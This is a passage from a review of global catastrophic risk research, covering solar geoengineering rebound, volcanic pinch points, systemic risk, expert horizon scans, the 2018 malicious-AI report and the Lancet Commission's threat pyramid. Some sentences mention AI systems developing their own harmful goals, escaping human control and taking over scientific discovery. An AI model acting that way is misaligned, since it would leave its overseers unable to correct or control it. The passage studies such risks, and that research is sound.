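Net benefit ≈ P(climate change alone ends civilisation) − P(a collapse stops the cooling) × P(the rebound makes the collapse permanent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that climate change alone has one chance in 1,000 of permanently ending technological civilisation, that a large enough collapse has one chance in 50 of happening during the programme, and that the rebound has one chance in ten of making that collapse permanent. The double catastrophe then has one chance in 500 of happening, and the particles do more harm than good. If the chance of collapse is one in 200 instead, the chance of a double catastrophe falls to one in 2,000 and the particles are worth using.

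Baum and colleagues do not estimate any of these probabilities. The rate of warming comes from climate simulations, but they write that there is "virtually zero understanding" of how well a society could cope with it after a collapse. They say only that they cannot rule out extinction, but they suggest that it might be right to avoid even researching the technology, so that later governments are not tempted to use it. A formula without numbers is weak support for that suggestion, especially as they also list ways to reduce the danger, such as using fewer particles, cutting emissions and spreading the equipment across many regions.

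The collapse would also have to stop every capable country from flying planes or balloons for a long time, but leave enough people alive for the rebound to matter. Researchers still disagree about how serious and how manageable a sudden stop would be, according to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (SRM stands for solar radiation management, the general term for reflecting sunlight). *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) revisited the question of whether large-scale cooling could be more dangerous than climate change.

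Climate scientists already knew about the rebound. Matthews and Caldeira had simulated it in 2007, and in 2011 Goes and colleagues found that the risk of interruption could make the particles a bad investment. But they had not considered what would cause the interruption. People would have strong reason to keep spraying for as long as they could, so an interruption seems unlikely without a disaster. Baum and colleagues pointed out that the most likely causes are disasters that would also leave people least able to survive the warming. They had connected known dangers, which is the kind of discovery the founders had promised, although the result remains a scenario and not a measured risk.

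### Moderate volcanoes in the wrong places

Volcanologists rank eruptions from 0 to 8 on the logarithmic Volcanic Explosivity Index. Researchers who study global catastrophes have mostly worked on eruptions of 7 or 8. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, a 7, put so much sulphur into the stratosphere that crops failed across Europe.

Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, argue that eruptions measuring 3 to 6 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) can also do worldwide damage if they happen near the networks on which trade depends. In 2010, a VEI 4 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland sent ash over Europe and closed its airspace, at a cost of $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was a VEI 6 and about 100 times larger, but it cost $374 million, or $740 million in 2021 prices. The smaller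 eruption was at least six times as expensive, even after inflation. This comparison shows that size alone is a poor guide to economic damage, though it does not count deaths, and two eruptions do not establish a general pattern.

Lara Mani of the Cambridge centre, earth scientist Paul Cole of the University of Plymouth, and Asaf Tzachor looked for places where shipping lanes, air routes, submarine cables or important factories lie within reach of a volcano capable of a moderate eruption. They kept those they considered most critical, such as busy straits that ships cannot easily avoid. They named seven "pinch points" and wrote that there could be more.

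| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What an eruption could interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun group, beside Taipei | Supplies and electricity for the maker of over 90% of the most advanced computer chips |
| China and North Korea | Mount Paektu, on the border | Air routes between Seoul and Japan; shipping in the Sea of Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Pinatubo, Mayon, Taal and others in the Philippines | Shipping and at least 17 submarine cables |
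| Strait of Malacca | Merapi, Sinabung and others in Indonesia | A route for 40% of world trade; flights around Singapore |
| Mediterranean | Vesuvius, Santorini, Campi Flegrei | The Suez Canal, ports and cables between continents |
| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn in Iceland | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Baker, Glacier Peak in the United States | Seattle's ports and airports; flights over the northern United States and Canada |

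Unlike a ranking by size, the method considers what people have built near the volcano. It also suggests a remedy, because companies and governments can't prevent an eruption but can move a cable, find a second supplier or plan another route. However, the selection relied on the judgement of three people, and the study is a short comment article with no scoring system or estimate of how often each site will have an eruption.

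Mani and colleagues wrote that volcano researchers had neglected this danger, with only a few recent studies mentioning it. But they took their largest loss estimates from a 2018 study at Cambridge's business school, which had modelled the effects of eruptions closing the airspace around Merapi and Mount Rainier. The study estimated that a magnitude 6 eruption could reduce world output over five years by up to $2.51 trillion at Merapi and $7.63 trillion at Rainier. Risk analysts had already studied individual cases, and Mani and colleagues brought those cases together on one map.

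These are economic losses. The world produced roughly $85 trillion a year at the time, so even the Rainier estimate is less than 2 per cent of five years' output. By the figures Bostrom and Ćirković gave, a loss of that size would come close to a global catastrophe, while the 2010 eruption would not count as one. None of the seven cases comes anywhere near extinction, and Mani and colleagues do not say otherwise. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* concludes that an eruption of magnitude 7 would probably cause a global catastrophe by disrupting the climate and food production, and that one of magnitude 8 or more could at worst end civilisation or humanity. Researchers who care mainly about existential risk still have good reason to concentrate on the largest eruptions.

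### What happened to the cables

Specialists have since tested part of the argument. In *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network*, Clare, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found eleven eruptions since the 1850s that had damaged submarine cables or cut their connections on land. The eruptions ranged from 0 to 6 on the index, so cables were not safe from even the smallest class of eruption. This supports Mani and colleagues, although larger eruptions generally damaged longer stretches of cable.

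But most large eruptions near cables did not damage them. Clare and colleagues identified 18 eruptions rated 4 or more within 400 kilometres of a working fibre-optic cable, and only two of these broke one. Those two volcanoes were within about 16 kilometres of a cable, while the others were more than 40 kilometres away. Volcanoes account for less than 1 per cent of cable damage, largely because planners already survey the seabed and choose routes that avoid them. Cable engineers had understood the danger, even though Clare and colleagues found no earlier study devoted to it.

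The worst effects were on small islands, not on world trade. In eight of the eleven cases, the eruption cut the only cable to an island or region. The 2022 eruption of the Hunga volcano cut Tonga off from the global network just when it needed help, and stopped remittances, which make up around 40 per cent of the economy. An earthquake in 2006 came closest to the global disruption Mani and colleagues feared. It damaged nine cables in the Luzon Strait, reduced Hong Kong's capacity by 80 per cent and kept eleven repair ships busy for seven weeks.

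Hunga was also the most intense eruption that modern instruments have recorded. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) attributes its small effect on the rest of the world to its position in the middle of the Pacific, far from important infrastructure. This agrees with the volcano study, but Mani co-wrote both papers, so it is not independent confirmation. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues add that the index is a poor guide to cooling as well, because the effect on the climate depends more on the amount of sulphur released, the volcano's latitude and the season.

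### Two literatures on connected risks

Researchers outside the existential-risk centres had been studying chains of failure for years. By 2003 economists were using "systemic risk" for the danger that a whole system fails, not just one part of it. Others wrote about cascading failures, "synchronous failure" and "polycrisis", a term for crises that make one another worse. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and finds that it has few connections with research on global catastrophes. This earlier work mostly deals with smaller disasters, while people who study the worst outcomes have often looked at one hazard at a time.

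Arnscheidt and colleagues, most of them at the Cambridge centre, try to join the two. They distinguish a hazard, such as a new virus, from the vulnerability of the society it strikes and from amplification, the process that makes the final damage larger than the initial damage. For example, air travel helps turn a virus into a pandemic, and export bans help turn a poor harvest into a food crisis. They also describe latent risk, which people create now but which becomes active only under later conditions. The cooling programme in "Double Catastrophe" fits this description, because its risk would become active only if something stopped the programme.

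Connections between countries can protect them as well as endanger them. Trade, for example, lets a country with a failed harvest buy food from one with a good harvest. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. The researchers think the danger of very large failures has grown, but their framework includes no measurements of how much.

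Choosing the safest place to live through a disaster involves a similar trade-off. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on how well different places could withstand nuclear war, large eruptions, pandemics, the loss of electricity and other disasters. They found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but even it would need trade. A remote island can close its borders to keep out a disease, but it may lack the factories to make its own medicine. Wind and solar power reduce a country's need for imported fuel, but both would produce less under a darkened sky.

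Jehn and colleagues found 75 relevant documents by searching a database for the field's usual terms. They then asked experts on volcanoes, food, cyberattacks and societal collapse what was missing, and added another 77. The search had missed about half of the documents, many of them because their authors had not described their subject as global catastrophic risk. Specialists had already studied many parts of the problem, and the centres were more original in putting them together.

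*Extinction of the human species* concludes that many familiar dangers are unlikely to kill everyone on their own but could do so in combination. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for example, struck a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions in India. A society recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to deal with a second threat it could otherwise have managed. If so, researchers who assess each danger separately may underestimate the total risk.

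### AI as a risk factor

Toby Ord called this idea an "existential risk factor" in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. It is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. It might not end humanity, but it could lead the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons or to develop new ones.

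Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI could make other existential dangers worse without becoming superintelligent. Countries that fear losing a technological race may cooperate less, neglect safety and spend money on autonomous weapons, leaving fewer resources for addressing other dangers. They present this as a hypothesis and deliberately say little about the benefits of AI, so they describe how AI could increase the danger from war or disease but do not assess whether it increases or reduces the total risk.

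*Expert Assessment* (2025) describes how AI could link previously separate systems, allowing a fault or attack to spread between them. Its example is farming, where AI may raise yields but also expose food supplies to accidents and cyberattacks. Tzachor, who co-wrote the volcano study, had warned of this in 2022. If many farms depend on the same software, one error could affect all of them at once, much as a shared catastrophe model can mislead many insurers.

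*Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists' work with the Future of Life Institute, concludes that AI risk comes from interactions and does not belong to any one field. Most of the project's workshop memos pair AI with one other danger. This is a sensible way to get specialists talking, but it could miss chains that involve several dangers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful standard for such claims. Cyberattacks, economic shocks, military errors and infrastructure failures all happen without advanced AI, so researchers need to show how AI changes their likelihood, scale or speed, or people's ability to control them. Anyone who calls the result existential must also explain how it would cause extinction or the permanent loss of what humanity needs to recover.

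It is hard to show that AI increases the risk of accidental nuclear war. The Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* warns that the combination of AI-enabled cyber capabilities and old systems for controlling nuclear weapons raises the risk of miscalculation. But a training tape and a flock of geese caused nuclear false alarms long before modern AI. Researchers would need evidence that AI makes such alarms more frequent or more convincing, or leaves officers less time to discover the mistake. They would also have to consider whether AI could help officers recognise false alarms.

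## Surveys and workshops of experts from many fields

Most new technologies have no record of disasters to count and no reliable model to run, so researchers ask experts what might go wrong. The founders of the centres expected better answers from a mix of experts from different fields. For example, a biologist may mention a technique that a security specialist recognises as a possible weapon. But experts in a group can talk one another into mistakes or defer to whoever is most senior. Researchers use structured expert elicitation to limit these problems, and the Cambridge centre has used it mostly in its horizon scans for little-noticed developments.

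### How the procedure works

The Cambridge scans adapt the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, learn what the others think and revise their answers. Two scans of biological engineering describe the steps in detail: *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020).

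| Step | What happens | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Private suggestions | Each expert submits two to five issues before the group meets | The first or most senior speaker sets the agenda |
| A common level of detail | Experts avoid topics as broad as "regulation" or as narrow as a single meeting | Vague topics score well because they cover so much |
| Anonymous scoring | Everyone gives every issue a score of up to 1,000 for plausibility, novelty and impact | People defer to colleagues or support their friends' ideas |
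| Background research | At least two people who did not propose an issue investigate it | Specialists exaggerate the importance of their own subject |
| Discussion | Experts share what they know; in the 2020 scan, the proposer had to wait until three others had spoken | Useful knowledge stays private, or the proposer's opinion dominates |
| Anonymous rescoring | Everyone scores the remaining issues again in private | People go along with the majority in the room |

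Some people give high scores to everything, and some use a much wider range than others. The organisers therefore convert each score into a z-score:

z = (score − that person's average score) ÷ that person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores vary. Suppose one expert's scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 50, and another's average 300 with a standard deviation of 200. If the first gives an issue 600 and the second gives it 700, both z-scores are 2. The organisers then average the z-scores for each issue, without requiring the experts to agree.

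Kemp and colleagues cite research in which this kind of procedure did well against prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Bonnie Wintle, who led the 2017 scan, co-wrote that research. Such a comparison also requires questions whose answers soon become known, such as who will win an election. Participants in a horizon scan judge which developments will matter to society over the next twenty years, and it may never become clear who was right.

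### Two scans of biological engineering

The 2017 scan had 27 participants, all based in Britain or the United States. They came from universities, industry, security and policy, with backgrounds in the natural sciences, engineering, the social sciences and the humanities. They submitted 70 issues, scored them to cut the list to 34, and met in Cambridge in November 2016 to choose the final 20.

The 20 included gene drives, which are genetic changes that can spread through a wild population much faster than ordinary inheritance allows; yeast that criminals could use to make opiates; and the chance that a hacker could alter a DNA sequence in a database, so that a laboratory unknowingly produces a harmful organism. The last requires knowledge of both computer security and genetics, so a mixed group should be good at noticing this kind of danger.

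In 2019 a larger group repeated the exercise. Its 38 members came from six continents, and 15 of them worked in the humanities or social sciences. They reduced 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. The new list included "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers and may not ask what the experiments are for. It also included drugs that a government might use to make its people more obedient.

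Kemp and colleagues also secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues than the rest, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative proposals reached the final list, compared with 16 of the other 74. Nine proposals are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that experts keep some of their more unusual ideas to themselves unless asked.

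Discussion seems to have changed the ranking a great deal. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation worked. But only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop, so a different group produced the second set of scores. Participants who did change their minds may also have responded to a persuasive speaker rather than to better evidence.

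The scans also found fewer unknown issues than the word "novel" suggests. On average, 69 per cent of the 2020 participants had already heard of each issue on the final list. Wintle and colleagues were looking for issues that were relatively unknown outside biological engineering. A scan can usefully bring those to the attention of officials and other scientists, but that is different from discovering a danger that specialists had missed.

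Few of the issues could lead to a global catastrophe. The 2017 list includes corporate espionage and an international agreement on sharing genetic resources, and many entries on both lists are mainly opportunities, such as crops that can cope with a changing climate. Kemp and colleagues mention that a future scan could be limited to catastrophic risks.

### How the predictions fared

Both scans sorted issues by whether they would become most relevant within five years, in five to ten years, or later. Kemp and colleagues looked back briefly at four issues from 2017, three of which appear below. The last two rows compare their own predictions with well-known later events.

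| Issue | Scan and predicted timing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017, within 5 years | He Jiankui announced the birth of two gene-edited girls in 2018 |
| Enhanced photosynthesis in crops | 2017, within 5 years | A 2018 field study reported about 20% more plant matter |
| Adaptable technology against new pandemics | 2017, after more than 10 years | COVID-19 vaccines based on earlier work were in trials by May 2020 |
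| Designing proteins for a chosen function | 2020, within 5 years | Protein design shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry |
| Replacement organs from pigs | 2020, after more than 10 years | Surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig's heart into a patient in January 2022 |

The subjects were well chosen, but two developments that the groups expected to take more than a decade arrived within three years. The category is vague enough that the forecast for pig organs can be partly defended, since a single transplant does not make them a routine treatment. The pandemic entry is harder to defend. Its examples included adaptable influenza vaccines and antibodies grown in plants, but not messenger RNA, the technology behind some of the first COVID-19 vaccines. A government that relied on the list would have known that adaptable vaccines were important, but not how soon it would need them or which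 technology to support.

The scans' two lists of 20 also omit "mirror life", organisms that would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that some scientists now fear mirror life could cause human extinction. The 2017 group did discuss a similar danger, that microbes with an altered genetic code might spread unchecked in the wild because they would be harder for viruses to attack.

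Five examples and one omission are not a fair sample, because successes are easier to remember than failed predictions. Kemp and colleagues cite a long-term Delphi study of health care in which 14 of 18 predictions proved accurate. They also write that scans in conservation identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them. But they do not say how many of the issues those scans raised never became important.

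### The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, came out of a workshop that the Oxford and Cambridge centres organised together. Its contributors included AI researchers, computer security specialists and experts on weapons and politics. They considered technology that already existed or was plausible within about five years, and expected it to change threats in three ways:

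- **More of the same attacks.** AI would do work that had required skilled people, so more attackers could afford it and each could reach more targets.
- **New attacks.** Some would be impractical for people to carry out unaided, and others would exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders use.
- **Attacks of a different character.** A typical attack would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

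The report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers consider how others might misuse their results, and that the AI field borrow good practice from areas such as computer security. It also recommended bringing a wider range of people into the discussion.

The report is better described as a jointly written argument than as a product of structured expert elicitation, which is what the University of Cambridge called it. It has little in common with the biology scans. It contains no anonymous scores and assigns no probabilities to its predictions, so nobody can grade it like a set of forecasts.

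Later events support the report's expectation that existing kinds of attack would increase. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI had made attacks faster and cheaper but not novel. This suggests that the new kinds of attack the report expected had not become a major part of the problem, at least in computer security. However, cheaper attacks were the easiest of the three changes to predict, because people generally use automation to make work cheaper. The centre's finding also came more than eight years after the report, well beyond its five-year horizon, and provides little evidence about the report's predictions for physical attacks or propaganda.

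The report may have had more influence on how companies publish research. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. The University of Cambridge told government assessors that OpenAI had delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation" and that the decision changed behaviour across the AI community.

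The recommendation and the decision match, but the university supported its claim with a statement from a manager at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and not from anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI employees were also among the report's co-authors, and Brundage joined the company later in 2018, so the report was not simply outside advice. People already worried about misuse may have written the report and then acted on the same worry at work. The workshop could still have helped them work out what to do and defend an unpopular decision afterwards. The Cambridge researchers later worked with the Partnership on AI on more detailed guidance about publishing.

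It is also unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

### The Lancet Commission

The medical journal *The Lancet* set up its Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022. Its co-chairs were Natalia Kanem, then head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, director of the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which estimates how much illness and death different causes produce worldwide. In IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), Murray said the commissioners included heads of public health institutions, young people's representatives, major funders, and current and former heads of state. There were eventually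 35 commissioners. They had hoped to finish by the end of 2024 but presented their report in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

The commission examined hundreds of possible threats and classed 17 as catastrophic. According to HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026), a threat qualified if it could cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100, there was enough data to model it, and governments could do something about it.

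The researchers measured losses in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A billion DALYs is roughly the burden of two COVID-19 pandemics. For each threat, the researchers modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the difference between the two is the loss that good policy could avoid.

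The commission arranged the threats in a pyramid. The top level contains the two that it thinks could cause human extinction this century, which are the malicious use of AI and nuclear war followed by famine. The next level contains 15 other catastrophic threats, including obesity, smoking, climate change, natural pandemics and poor education. The lowest level covers the many other causes that affect health.

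| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, in billions of DALYs |
|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

Dockrill gives the figure for obesity, and the others come from The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026). One person may suffer from several of the causes at once, so adding the overall burdens together would count some losses more than once.

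The estimates for AI and obesity look equally precise but depend on very different evidence. Doctors have recorded the effects of obesity in millions of patients. Nuclear war has no comparable record, but the commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. AI has never caused a disaster on that scale, so the commission had to rely on forecasts.

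Those forecasts came from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Anderson (2026) describes in *Is The World Ending?*. The institute asked 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, how likely various catastrophes were by 2100. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 0.4 per cent, while the AI specialists put it at 3 per cent.

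The expected loss is seven and a half times as large on the specialists' estimate as on the superforecasters'. If extinction would cost, say, 500 billion DALYs, the expected loss is 2 billion on the superforecasters' estimate, about the same as the commission's figure for climate change, and 15 billion on the specialists'. The commission's own calculation is more complicated, since it compares two possible futures, but its result must also depend heavily on which estimate it chose. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the report acknowledges "wide divergence" among the forecasters.

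The category's name is also misleading. Common Dreams quotes the report as including "loss of control" over an AI system that develops its own harmful goals. That could happen without a malicious person, and preventing it would take different measures from stopping a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

The commission's method is nevertheless a useful check on the founders' argument about priorities. Bostrom's case for putting extinction first depends on the enormous number of people who might live in the distant future. The commission counted losses only up to 2100, and AI misuse and nuclear war still easily passed its threshold, so one need not be a longtermist to think these threats deserve attention. But obesity ranks above both on the same measure, which means the measure alone cannot explain why the two extinction threats are at the top of the pyramid. The commission evidently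 thought, as Bostrom did, that extinction was different in kind.

It is hard to show that the earlier centres influenced the tournament or the commission. The tournament's question about extinction by 2100 is much like the one the Oxford institute asked at its 2008 conference, and the idea of comparing nuclear war, pandemics and AI in one study also came from the earlier centres. But the commission took its AI figures from the tournament and most of its health data from Murray's institute. By then worries about AI were so widespread that the commissioners could have learned of them from sources other than Oxford or Cambridge.

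The timing suggests that the commission followed public concern about AI. AI was not among the threats Murray named in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. By October 2023, when the commissioners met in Addis Ababa, it was on the list of candidates, according to the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA). By then AI companies and thousands of researchers had publicly discussed the danger.

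The method was also unsuitable for finding new dangers because it required enough data. The commission left out mirror life because nobody has made it yet and its effects are too uncertain to estimate. In a CSIS interview before publication, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, Murray called AI misuse a "wildcard" that the commission had to take into account, though there was little data on it either. The commission had a better reason to leave out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to cause extinction before 2100. *Trouble on the horizon*, a 2024 review of research on invasive species, argues that asking experts about priority issues is not horizon scanning, which looks for early signs of change. By that standard, the Lancet Commission's work was not horizon scanning, because it compared threats that were already known.

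### Invitations, scores and agreement

Whatever procedure it follows, a group can draw only on what its members know. A small panel, including Wintle and Ó hÉigeartaigh, recruited the participants for the 2020 scan. Kemp and colleagues admit that most came from rich countries and that industry, policymakers and ordinary communities were underrepresented. Travel and other commitments narrowed the group further, and nobody from Peru, Zambia or Malaysia attended the workshop.

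The definition of the field also affects which topics are listed. At the November 2016 workshop, the participants voted to remove brain–machine interfaces from their final list because they did not consider them biological engineering. Three years later, a list based on a broader definition included electronic probes that connect to nerve cells.

A proper test of the scans would compare the issues the experts chose with the ones they rejected. If the rejected issues turned out to be important as often as the chosen ones, the scoring and discussion would have added nothing. Kemp and colleagues published all their score sheets, so researchers could already run this test on the issues that were supposed to become relevant by 2025. They suggested reviewing the accuracy of future scans, but their own review of the 2017 scan was a single paragraph that didn't grade the issues. The Lancet Commission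 has proposed a permanent monitor to reassess its threats, and this monitor could also keep a record of its predictions.

Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they often read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. If n people make equally reliable estimates, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is only as good as the average of this many independent people:

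n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 38 people have a correlation of 0.5, their average estimate is about as accurate as that of two independent people. Inviting a thousand more people of the same kind would hardly improve it. Anonymous scoring stops participants from copying one another, but it cannot remove mistakes they all shared beforehand. Inviting people from different fields helps only if their errors are different. For example, a biologist and a philosopher who both learned about AI from Bostrom's "Superintelligence" may count as one opinion on AI.

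## Criticism of the field's values, funding and membership

Critics say that researchers on existential risk learned the subject from the same few books and so came to share moral assumptions as well as factual mistakes. They also say that a small group with unusual values and rich backers decided for everybody what counts as a catastrophe. Several of these critics worked at the centres.

### Three waves of research

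The field has changed since Bostrom's 2002 paper, so a criticism may apply to some researchers and not others. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the field's history up to 2020 into three "waves" with different definitions, values and methods. In the first, during the 2000s, researchers hoped that technology would lead to a posthuman future and studied what might prevent it. The second grew with effective altruism after 2009, and its members wanted to create as much value as possible over the long term. Researchers in the third draw on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, concentrate on how global systems fail, and care less about ethics. Noah Taylor uses a similar scheme in *Existential Risks in Peace and Conflict Studies* (2023) and thinks the emphasis on becoming posthuman weakened in the second wave.

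Beard and Torres warn that many scholars moved between the waves and that the later waves did not replace the earlier ones. Neither is a neutral historian. Torres is a prominent critic of longtermism, and Beard was a programme manager at the Cambridge centre when Beard and Bronson (2023) published *A Brief History of Existential Risk*. Much of that centre's recent work on connected disasters belongs to the third wave, but researchers in all three waves still use Bostrom's definition, which comes from the first.

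### Values that few people share

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, made the best-known attack on the field's values. Carla Zoe Cremer was then at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, who had led the 2020 horizon scan, was at the Cambridge centre. They called the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism:** it would be good for people to use technology to become beings with much longer lives and greater abilities.
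- **Total utilitarianism:** the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so creating another happy person counts as a gain.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations, people ought to choose whatever will probably have the best effects on the distant future, even over helping people alive today.

These beliefs support the astronomical waste argument. They also have the strange consequence that if humans lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without much new technology, this would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

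Their evidence about what people believe is thin. In a version published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Total utilitarians are a small part of that group. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men. This shows who joined the association but not how many other people would accept its ideas, which they admit nobody knows. The American and Chinese studies described earlier are better evidence, and they support the claim that Bostrom's priorities are unusual.

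Defenders of the field can reply that extinction is bad on almost any moral view. Cremer and Kemp agree, and mention the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports Baum's conclusion that concern for the near future is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophe, though a few make sense only for someone who also cares about the distant future.

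This argument is a good defence of food reserves or of efforts to prevent nuclear war, but it does not justify treating extinction as vastly worse than a war that kills billions, or treating a halt in technological progress as a catastrophe. Those claims still depend on beliefs that many people reject.

Toby Ord tried to avoid the problem in *The Precipice* by defining existential risk as a threat to "humanity's longterm potential" without specifying what that potential is. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify every threat to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. They concede that an asteroid impact or a nuclear winter would destroy futures that nearly everyone values. The disagreement is about less obvious cases, such as whether slowing technology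 would endanger humanity or protect it.

They propose studying the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. This would at least prevent some confusion. For example, journalists repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe in the next century as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and permanent tyranny. But researchers would still need some idea of what matters to choose which dangers to study first.

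Cremer and Kemp also complained that researchers who expected most of the danger to come from new technology rarely proposed stopping it. Ord, for example, recommended research on making advanced AI safe rather than a moratorium. Many of his colleagues assumed that somebody would build any powerful technology sooner or later. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp cited a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research.

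This part of their criticism is now out of date for the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which both want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) still finds a kind of fatalism in MIRI's writings, in which a superintelligent AI takes over scientific discovery and people no longer direct it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, whose researchers study the harm AI does now, instead sees technology as a product of particular places and political choices. The two institutes do differ, but MIRI must also believe that people can still make such choices, since it asks governments to stop AI companies.

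Critics also complained that speculative dangers get too much attention because nobody can rule them out. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, and how it could plausibly do so, instead of looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar standard for claims about AI. Such a standard would exclude some far-fetched scenarios, but it could also exclude a real danger that has no precedent, which was Price's worry.

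### Genocide and colonial destruction

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in *Endgame Philosophy*, object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes slavery, the world wars and genocide, which he noted had happened to several Native American nations. Bostrom called such events tragic for the people affected, but he thought that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

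Schuster and Woods argue that genocide concerns the whole species because its perpetrators try to decide which kinds of human being may exist, and no political system can guarantee that others won't try again. They also accuse the field of ignoring what survivors know. They quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through the ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that other people fear from climate change. When Schuster and Woods repeated Bostrom's database search in March 2020, they found 100 papers on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide, but they saw no sign that existential-risk researchers had learned from Indigenous responses to genocide.

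Defining existential risk by scale need not imply that smaller disasters are unimportant, just as doctors who reserve "pandemic" for diseases that spread widely do not consider local outbreaks trivial. A permanent worldwide regime that enslaved or murdered whole peoples would also count as existential under Bostrom's definition, because it would drastically reduce humanity's potential. If thousands of papers already deal with genocide, a new centre has some reason to work on something else.

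Bostrom sorted disasters by size, but he also argued that preventing the existential ones should come first, so his categories affect who gets help. The complaint about missing knowledge is stronger still, because researchers have very little evidence about how people live through the collapse of their society, and the history of colonised peoples is some of the best they have. Schuster and Woods note that most scholars in the field now prefer the broader category of global catastrophic risk. That category includes disasters that leave survivors, although it would still exclude a genocide in one country.

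### Emergency powers in humanity's name

Governments often justify exceptional measures by declaring something a threat to national security. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed a similar framework for protecting humankind as a whole, because he feared that treating existential risks as national security matters could make them worse.

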